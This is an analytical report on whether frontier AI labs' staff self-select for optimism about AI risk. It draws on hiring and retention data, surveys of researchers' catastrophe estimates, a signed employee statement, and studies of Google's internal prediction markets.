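A founder's optimism can then spread to the staff through hiring. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2005) used an economic model to show that a manager with strong beliefs about what to do will attract employees with similar beliefs, because people sort themselves in the labour market. In the model, a company might welcome this because shared beliefs give it direction. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005), a study of chief executives and 467 employees in 32 organisations, found that members of the same organisation had similar personalities and values. Like the other tests of Schneider's model, it did not measure beliefs about risk.

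The unilateralist's curse is weaker when potential founders consult each other. If all ten people pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the upward bias would disappear, and the typical error would shrink to about a third of one person's. Even without talking to the others, a founder who knew that nine people had considered the same project and declined could treat this as evidence against it. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar correction, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Partial consultation has a less certain effect. If it makes the ten people's errors correlate at 0.5, the most optimistic person will be only 1.1 standard deviations too hopeful on average, but the group may now share a mistake that its members cannot detect by comparing estimates.

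Fear of rivals changes the argument more deeply. A founder who expects other companies to build advanced AI anyway only has to believe that one more lab would improve the outcome, and can believe this even with a high P(doom). The founder may even be the most worried of the ten, so we can't infer from the curse that founders underestimate the danger of AI.

Self-selection can still distort founders' views of what their own lab will achieve. Suppose ten very worried people each consider founding a safer lab, and that such a lab would make no difference to the outcome. If their errors in estimating the lab's benefit are independent, the person with the highest estimate will on average overrate it by about 1.5 standard deviations, however high that person's P(doom).

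## Where do frontier labs find their staff?

Frontier labs recruit from universities, large technology companies, one another, and a community that formed around the fear of an AI catastrophe. People join that community partly because of what they believe about the risk, while someone who moves from Google to OpenAI for better pay may have no settled view of the risk. How much self-selection narrows the range of beliefs among a lab's staff therefore depends on where the lab hires.

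### The AI safety community

A student who worries about AI can meet the same books and arguments at every step from a campus club to a lab. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical computer science undergraduate who joins a student group, reads books like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and then takes a job building language models. The paper presents this as close to a real career path. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (34th Street Magazine, 2026) describes an example of an early step, the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students chatted about their careers.

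Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its recruiting and research reinforce each other. Ahmed gave more detail in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink. Recruits tended to come from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics and philosophy, and they read the same few books. Members posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. The job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice service for effective altruists, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce existential risk.

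Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this work an ethnography and draws on it to describe close-knit networks that share a jargon, rely on trust and risk becoming a monoculture. A shared vocabulary makes objections quicker to state, but it becomes a problem when few outsiders check the work. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine seriously discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers and a single coder provide only weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, people who join different labs from this community may bring some of the same untested assumptions.

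Ahmed and colleagues studied a movement rather than any lab's workforce, so their ethnography can't show how many lab employees came through the community, or how their estimates of the risk compare with their colleagues'. Ahmed is also a critic of the movement who regards many of its fears as speculative. Members of the community disagree about whether the risk is manageable, and Ahmed describes a subset who want to halt AI development until proper safeguards exist. People from the same clubs and forums can therefore end up working for a lab or strongly opposing it, and much of the sorting by belief may happen only when someone decides whether to accept a lab's job offer.

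Training programmes help people move from the clubs into the jobs. The best known include MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and ARENA, a boot camp for research engineers. BlueDot offers courses. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary summary, reports that 37 percent of BlueDot's 2022 cohort went on to work full-time in AI safety, though not necessarily at a lab.

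The same summary estimates that the whole AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them in technical work. Zeki Data, a British firm cited in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. If all 600 technical safety workers worked at those companies, they would make up only about 3 percent of that group. The estimate of the field's size is rough, but it would have to be at least ten times too low for the safety community to supply even a third of these staff. The community can dominate a small lab or a safety team, but the large labs have to hire most of their people elsewhere.

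### Anthropic's founders and early staff

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab that grew out of this community. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. In Nolan's November article on Anthropic's culture, former employees said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. 赵's Chinese-language profile of Dario Amodei, *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, quotes someone who dealt with the founders often at the time and remembered fear of Altman as their rallying cry.

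Anthropic's founders did not think AI was safe. In a 2022 memo, reported by the Washington Post and quoted on Slashdot, Amodei put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. The founders had selected themselves much more for believing they could do better than OpenAI than for thinking the risk was low.

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. The link has continued at senior levels. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's best-known philanthropic organisations, joined in January 2025, and Carlsmith followed later that year from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. The company's leaders play down the connection. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* objects to a Wired article in which Daniela Amodei said she did not identify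 with the term "effective altruism", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said it was not a theme of the organisation. These remarks may be sincere, since Ahmed met people who wore the movement's merchandise while saying that they only liked the community. If so, a count of self-described effective altruists would understate how many employees had learned to think about AI in the same places.

Anthropic also screened candidates with a "culture interview", even for back-office and policy jobs, according to former employees and an archived careers page, both cited in the Washington Post piece. One hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that it was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. If interviewers rewarded agreement about the company's role, they would have narrowed the range of beliefs among staff, whereas favouring people who speak up when they think the company is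 wrong could have made judgements within the company more independent.

Dario Amodei works deliberately to maintain shared purpose at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, reports that he says he spends between a third and 40 percent of his time on it. Amodei said Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts, which lets him speak to them without a filter. This frankness helps collective judgement by giving staff more evidence, but it also means they get much of that evidence from one person, along with his interpretation of it.

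Growth has made this harder. Quiroz-Gutierrez put Anthropic's headcount at 2,500 in June 2026, and *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put it at 3,500 in October. Nolan reported more than 5,000 by late November. Press figures may lag behind the true number, but if these are roughly right, at least half of the November staff had worked there for less than six months.

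### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind, by contrast, attracted many academics who wanted to do open-ended science. A former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products for Google. The lab also tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. These changes gave researchers who had chosen DeepMind for its freedom a reason to leave that was unrelated to concerns about catastrophe.

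Meta competed for researchers by offering very high pay. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* recounts that in summer 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Amodei refused to match the offers, saying that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Very high pay can attract people with all sorts of views about risk. Refusing to match it may narrow that range at the company that refuses, because the employees who stay are more likely to be the ones who care about its mission.

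The retention figures below come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, as reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The hiring ratios and growth rates come from Zeki, a data firm, and cover research and advanced engineering staff. The last column follows from the growth rates. If a workforce grows by 152 percent in a year, at least 60 percent of it must be new, even if nobody has left.

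| Lab | Still there after two years | Hires per leaver | Average annual growth since 2022 | Minimum share with under a year's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% | 60% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 49% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – | – |

The hiring ratios make Anthropic look much better at keeping people than it is. If two companies each start the year with 100 employees and lose 10, but one hires 30 people and the other hires 160, their ratios are 3 and 16, even though employees were equally likely to leave either company. On SignalFire's measure of retention, Anthropic was only two points ahead of DeepMind. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) pointed out that even that comparison is shaky for young companies.

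Many people who leave one lab go to another. Zeki found that 25 percent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In SignalFire's 2025 data, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the fashionable new company, but found its size striking.

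People also move in groups. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Researchers who move bring evidence and habits of thought with them, so two labs that agree may be drawing on some of the same people's experience. Such moves could also sort staff by belief, with the most worried researchers gathering at one lab. Data on where people moved can't distinguish these effects, because they don't include what those people believed.

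### One insider's view of OpenAI

The most direct description of what ordinary staff believe comes from an OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao. In a comment on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, leogao wrote that many people worried about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Leogao also thought that the "vast majority" of OpenAI's staff did not take extinction risk from advanced AI seriously, and that probably a majority did not really take artificial general intelligence seriously either. Leogao compared them to the average Amazon employee, who presumably has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones.

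This is one person's impression of a company with thousands of employees, and "seriously" could mean several things. An employee might put the chance of extinction at 5 percent if asked, but otherwise never think about it. The yearly doubling that leogao described does match independent data from Zeki, which put the growth rate of OpenAI's technical staff at 97 percent. Another commenter disputed the comparison with Amazon. OpenAI had once employed many people with strong views about safety, so the indifference might have arisen because some of them left and others like them stopped applying.

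If leogao is right, most OpenAI staff have no considered belief about catastrophe, contrary to the usual picture of a lab full of confident optimists. This would not make the company's judgement more independent, because people without their own view tend to accept the one their employer has published. It would also be hard to change through hiring, because, according to leogao, recruitment becomes much more difficult when a company insists on people who share its outlook.

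### Does growth dilute a founding worldview?

There is some evidence of dilution at Anthropic. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Amodei reportedly worried that new hires were not there for the mission (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*). With so many recent recruits, the culture has probably changed somewhat.

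But a wider range of views among the staff may not extend to the people who make decisions. Suppose a lab's 500 early employees put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent on average, and the lab then hires 4,500 people whose average is 5 percent. The company-wide average falls to 6.5 percent. If early employees hold 15 of the 20 posts that control releases, and the people in those posts match the average of their group, the average among the decision-makers is still about 16 percent. A survey of all staff would therefore understate the estimates of the people who control releases.

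Formal power at Anthropic has stayed with a very small group. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The special class of stock for other employees carries a vote only on limited matters. Informal influence may also be concentrated. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, describes Amodei as seldom listening to people outside an inner circle and reports investors' complaints that he ignores even experienced technology executives.

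The founders don't control everything, since a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic intends the trust to be independent. We also can't infer what people believe from who holds the votes, and the seven co-founders may disagree about a particular model. To find out whether the senior group thinks alike, a researcher would need to know who takes part in release decisions, where those people worked before, and what they predicted privately before they met.

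As Anthropic grows, recruits from Google or Amazon may care less about extinction than its founders did, and that will make the staff more varied. But growth won't add the view that nobody should be building these systems, because people who hold it mostly don't apply. A larger staff also doesn't help when the company consults only a few employees, as Anthropic did when it surveyed sixteen.

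## What do people at frontier labs believe about the risk?

No frontier lab appears to have published a survey asking staff how likely they think a catastrophe is, or whether they believe developers can keep the danger acceptably low. Anthropic did survey sixteen of its employees, but about what a model could do. Outsiders have to infer what staff believe from interviews, surveys that mostly group lab staff with other AI experts, public remarks by a few prominent employees, and a statement that more than a thousand employees signed in July 2026.

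### Interviews with lab researchers

The most detailed evidence comes from the 2025 interviews about AI that automates AI research. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 14 percent of those they invited. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left such a lab, nine were academics, three worked at other companies and two at nonprofits. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts made through the safety fellowship MATS. This recruitment probably favoured people who already took the subject seriously, although the team also asked participants to suggest researchers they disagreed with.

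In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, participants discussed whether they expected a clear path to automated AI research, and how much its risks worried them compared with other risks from AI. Most current lab researchers saw a clear path, but the four former lab researchers had mixed views. This could be because doubters tend to leave, but people may also change their minds after leaving, and four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. There were also exceptions to the divide between labs and universities. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected change to be much more gradual than the usual accounts of an intelligence explosion describe.

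Even if the seven current lab researchers had been a random sample and had all seen a clear path, the true share of lab researchers with that view could easily have been as low as 65 percent. Field and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude, to sort the transcripts into the categories used in the comparison by employer, and only the first author developed the themes. Another reader might have classified some of the answers differently.

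Twenty of the 25 people interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the lab researchers were probably among the twenty, since those who expressed little concern were largely academics. Participants in 18 interviews expected automated research to amplify every other risk, and those in 17 feared that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Lab researchers seem to have been unusually confident that they could build systems that automate AI research, and also worried about the consequences.

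University culture may explain the gap between labs and universities as much as selection by labs does. One professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion there risked looking like a crackpot. A lab researcher thought academics avoided the topic for fear of losing funding. These pressures could also make academics' errors correlated. A year after the interviews, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described dramatic leaps in the ability of frontier models to speed up AI research, which is closer to what the lab researchers had expected.

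### Estimates of catastrophe

Only one survey seems to have reported P(doom) separately for people at a frontier lab, and it dates from May 2021. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them (38 percent) replied. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

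The median answer was 30 percent overall and 26 percent among OpenAI respondents. The median for everyone who named an employer other than MIRI was also 26 percent, so OpenAI's researchers answered much like those at universities and a grant-making organisation. The median among MIRI staff was 70 percent. These groups are tiny. Only 27 respondents named an employer, and none of them named DeepMind. Bensinger wanted answers only from people who researched long-term AI topics, so the OpenAI figure does not describe the company's ordinary engineers.

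Bensinger knew the field well but overestimated how much its members agreed. He had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five such organisations would put the chance of catastrophe from a failure to solve technical safety problems above 10 percent. On a similar question in the survey, only 11 of 19 did.

AI researchers in general gave lower estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Among the 1,321 who answered one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median estimate was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

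Who chooses to answer a survey can affect the result more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard in which an audience answered almost the same question before a public event about the risk. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer panel's estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people from industry, gave estimates for two possible futures between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the Institute pooled the answers. The table compares the results with other estimates, including two by prominent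 Anthropic employees.

| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| OpenAI respondents to Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | 26% (median) |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (median) |
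| The same experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |

We can't rank these groups by how worried they are, because each row describes a different outcome and several have different deadlines. A looser definition of the outcome can greatly raise the estimate. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, counted any financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and participants judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

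Lab staff's estimates of the risk should also depend on how fast they expect progress to be. Suppose two people accept the panel's figures of 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress. One expects rapid progress with a probability of 20 percent and the other with a probability of 90 percent, and both expect slow progress otherwise. Their overall estimates are 3.6 and 9.2 percent. A lab researcher who sees a clear path to automated research should therefore have a higher P(doom) than a sceptical academic, unless the researcher also has more faith in safeguards. If a survey found that the two groups had the same P(doom), that could be a sign that lab staff were more optimistic about managing the risk.

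### Surveys that compare industry with academia

Surveys with larger samples usually have a category for "industry", but many people in it have never worked at a frontier lab. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses (10 percent). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them.

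| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
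| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

All the industry averages are multiples of one fourteenth, so they probably come from only 14 people. The safety averages probably come from seven. With groups this small, the gap of 0.3 between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated could easily be chance. The gap of 1.7 between academics and safety researchers is much too large to be chance, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, where Field also worked.

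Industry respondents were slightly less likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The interviews with lab researchers would suggest the opposite, which is a good reason not to equate "industry" with frontier labs. The main divide in Field's survey was between people who worked on safety and everyone else. If the same is true inside labs, a company's safety team could disagree with its product engineers more than those engineers disagree with academics.

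*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey of people who had written AI papers. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 percent. Of the 99,516 people invited in June and July 2024, about 7.6 percent started the survey, and the analysis used 4,260 responses (4.3 percent).

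O'Donovan and colleagues saw this as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. But asking people what worries them most does not measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone with a P(doom) of 10 percent might still worry most about misuse, because it seems almost certain to happen. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided asking for probabilities because they thought the numbers would hide the variety and uncertainty of researchers' views. The answers are also from mid-2024, before much of the progress that alarmed people at the labs.

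Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. Yet Karanam, the survey's main coder, reports in a summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in industry and academia. Among people who thought AGI was inevitable, 5 percent worried about extinction or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. These results suggest that researchers' worries may depend more on what they expect AI to become than on who employs them.

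Two forecasting studies also count against a strong affiliation effect. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts of AI progress from computer scientists, economists, policy experts and industry professionals in the first three rounds of its panel. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 differed from all other experts by a full standard deviation, the industry average would move by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, too little to be significant in a typical comparison between two groups of 76.

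This problem is smaller in the second study, because its industry participants came from the organisations that build frontier models. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found much more disagreement within each group than between AI company employees, economists and the other groups. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5 percent. The same people might differ more about catastrophe than about the economy, but the study is evidence that people who work for frontier AI companies don't necessarily have an unusual view of the future.

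### What researchers say off the record

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry, has interviewed researchers at frontier labs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers, for about an hour each, all off the record. In a conversation that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, Sun said she had asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all of them had no idea. Whatever their politics or other beliefs about AI, they thought it was a frightening time to be young and did not expect many jobs to be left.

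Sun's impression is that the vast majority of people in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years. This is hard to reconcile with the study by Karger and colleagues, in which the median AI company employee expected only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, in line with an ageing population. The two groups may have contained different people, views may have shifted by June, or people may speak more dramatically in conversation than when asked for a number. Sun did not use a fixed sample or publish a count, so the interviews are better evidence of which beliefs exist than of how common they are.

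The researchers had different reasons for building AI anyway. Some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. Others believed the technology was coming whatever they did, or wanted to secure their own position before a "permanent underclass" formed. These differences matter for the study of self-selection because only optimism comes close to a belief that the risk is manageable. A person who thinks advanced AI is inevitable could expect it to go badly and still take the job.

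Sun also met a few influential people in the wider AI community who did not mind whether humans stayed in control, or preferred that they didn't. Sun does not think this view is common inside the labs. But anyone who holds it could give a low P(doom) simply because they do not consider the loss of human control a catastrophe.

Status may also affect what people admit to believing. According to Sun, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and discourages young people from careers in AI safety, though technical safety research is less affected. Lab employees who fear the label may understate their worries in front of colleagues. People on a safety team could instead overstate theirs, if their colleagues treat a high risk estimate as a sign of seriousness.

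### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

The largest public expression of lab employees' views is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies. It warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories say that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

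According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories asked for slowing down to be made possible later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety.

On 28 July, when the list had 1,134 entries, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it under the same title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the people listed, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, some at companies that are not frontier labs. The list included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as researchers.

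Anthropic's signatories were probably between 15 and 21 percent of its staff, going by press reports of its headcount in June and October. OpenAI has thousands of employees, so its 330 signatories were at most about a sixth of its staff. That is compatible with leogao's impression that most of OpenAI's staff do not take extinction risk seriously. The signatories from Google and Meta were a tiny share of two very large workforces, most of whom do not build frontier models. Even if all 1,171 signatories had been among the 20,900 research and engineering staff whom Zeki counted at ten AI companies, they would have made up less than 6 percent of that group.

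These shares are lower limits on how many employees agreed with the statement. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen it, avoided public statements on principle, or thought its request was too weak. At Anthropic, the share who agreed could be anywhere from about a sixth to everyone.

Readers also can't infer from a signature how likely the signatory thinks a loss of control of AI is, because someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could want the option to slow down as well as someone who puts it at 50 percent. The signatories' published comments give different reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that companies and countries must slow together to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, thought American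 support was essential to the liberties of the free world. The signatories also include Amodei and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic a few weeks after signing and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives.

The thousand or so signatures also can't be counted as that many independent judgements. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, so their employees risked little by signing, and some may have followed their leaders or teammates. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories in July kept their names off the public list. Some of them may have feared a reaction from employers, colleagues or the public, although people also want privacy for ordinary reasons.

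### Do people who join think the risk is manageable?

The evidence is strongly against one version of the claim, that lab staff as a group are calm about the danger. Senior employees have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. Most of the lab researchers Field and colleagues interviewed probably saw automated AI research as one of the gravest risks, and press reports from autumn 2026 describe much wider alarm. There is no comparable evidence about ordinary staff, many of whom may have no considered view.

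The surveys did not include a question about whether they think the danger is *manageable*, so this is harder to establish. Hubinger said publicly in September 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The same week Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. Neither man seems to think the present course is safe, but both may think it could become safe if researchers make enough progress first. This conditional belief gives a person a reason to join a lab, and it would not show up in P(doom) estimates alone.

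*Pacing the Frontier* fits the same pattern. People who were sure that developers could manage the risk at any speed would have little reason to ask for a way to slow down, except as insurance. So its signatories probably doubt that safety can keep up with the fastest possible progress, but believe that a slower pace would help. The signatories are weaker evidence of what recruits believe, because most had presumably been in their jobs for some time and may have changed their minds since starting.

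Labs could also select people for their tolerance of risk, which would not show up in their estimates of risk. Axios points out that a P(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Two equally informed people could both settle on 10 percent, and one could find it acceptable given the possible benefits while the other found it intolerable. If only people like the first apply to a lab, its average estimate will be the same as everyone else's, but its staff will be much more willing than the public to go ahead.

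## Does working at a lab change what people believe?

People may join a lab with one view of AI risk and hold another a year later. Socialisation can change their views in several ways, some of which leave them better informed.

Suppose a new engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent, then lowers the estimate after a colleague explains a convincing safety experiment. If the experiment was sound, the engineer has learned something. But the engineer may also want to fit in, notice that nobody at lunch raises a particular objection, and avoid raising it too. Keeping quiet may not change the engineer's own belief, but it prevents colleagues from hearing the objection. The job may also include making the employer's case to customers, officials or job candidates, which means looking for reasons on one side. And most of the arguments the engineer hears come from people who chose to work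 there. Even if every argument is good, hearing ten reasons to go ahead and two to stop will mislead anyone who doesn't take that selection into account.

Nobody seems to have measured whether working at a frontier lab changes what people believe. The best evidence comes from a company whose employees bet on its future, from debating tournaments, and from experiments in which people see each other's guesses.

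### Betting on Google's future

From April 2005, Google let employees bet on questions such as how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) analysed 70,706 trades by 1,463 employees in 270 of these markets. The traders used an artificial currency, which Google converted into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. Prices in such a market work as forecasts. If a bet pays one unit when a project finishes on time, and it trades at 0.7, the traders collectively think the project has about a 70 percent chance of finishing on time.

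Google employees trading in prediction markets set fairly accurate prices overall, but they overpriced outcomes that would be good for Google by about 10 percentage points. In markets with two outcomes, bets on the one better for Google traded at an average of 46 percent, but only about 20 percent of them paid off. This optimism appeared only in questions about things employees could influence, such as whether a project would finish on time or a new office would open. Traders were too pessimistic, by about 10 points, about outside events that mattered to Google.

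Newly hired Google employees were modestly more optimistic than those who had been there longer. On a scale from −1 for the worst outcome for Google to +1 for the best, employees who joined a year later made bets about 0.05 more optimistic. This counts against the view that time inside a company must make people more optimistic about it. One possible reason is that new employees, most of whom came straight from university, may have mistaken team goals for forecasts until they saw a few missed. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet only 65 percent of the time.

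The overall bias also shrank, from about 21 points in 2005 to 3 in 2006 and 9 in 2007. Some of this was probably learning, and some was selection, since traders who did badly were less likely to keep trading. Both relied on questions that had an answer by the end of the quarter. Lab staff get that sort of feedback about product launches and test scores, but not about catastrophe, so an optimistic recruit could stay wrong for much longer.

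Cowgill and colleagues also had a record of where everyone sat. An employee was 12 to 20 percent more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away already held a bet on it. In the best-fitting formula, influence was inversely proportional to distance, so a colleague 50 feet away had a fifth as much influence as one ten feet away. People on different floors of a building agreed no more than people in different cities. Google (2008) described the trades of people in nearby cubicles as the best predictor the researchers had found. Working relationships had a smaller effect, and friendships did not strongly predict matching trades.

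Google moved its American employees about every 90 days, so the researchers could compare each trader with past, present and future neighbours. Trades resembled those of current officemates and of people who had sat close by three months earlier, but bore little relation to those of people who would sit close by three months later. If Google had simply seated like-minded people together, trades should have resembled those of future neighbours too. This is the strongest evidence here that colleagues change each other's opinions at work.

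Neighbours' influence did not necessarily make traders' beliefs worse. Someone who copies a neighbour's bet may have picked up real news about a project, in which case the matching trades reflect shared evidence. Many of the questions had little to do with the traders' main jobs, and Cowgill and colleagues suggest this may be why chance conversation mattered so much. Extinction risk could be a similar topic for a lab's product engineers, who may discuss it with whoever is nearby, but not for safety researchers, who study it as their main job.

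*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) added data from Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials to the Google data. At all three firms, the markets beat the forecasts of the company's own experts, with mean squared error up to 25 percent lower. The most notable bias was again the optimism at Google. A 2013 draft of the paper reports that traders at the anonymous firm, who forecast outside events such as commodity prices, showed almost no bias. It also reports that people at Google who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. They made only about a tenth of the trades, however, and experienced programmers at headquarters tended to bet the other way and made a profit.

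Such knowledgeable sceptics may be harder to find at a frontier lab. A Google programmer with no stake in Gmail could bet against a Gmail deadline, but almost everyone at a lab has a stake in whether its models are safe.

Google's traders were at least willing to contradict their managers. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and employees bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company".

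### Arguing for a side

Lab staff often have to argue that a model is safe enough to release. To find out whether arguing a case changes what people sincerely believe, researchers have to separate the effect of arguing from people's reasons for choosing a side. Debating tournaments do this by assigning sides at random.

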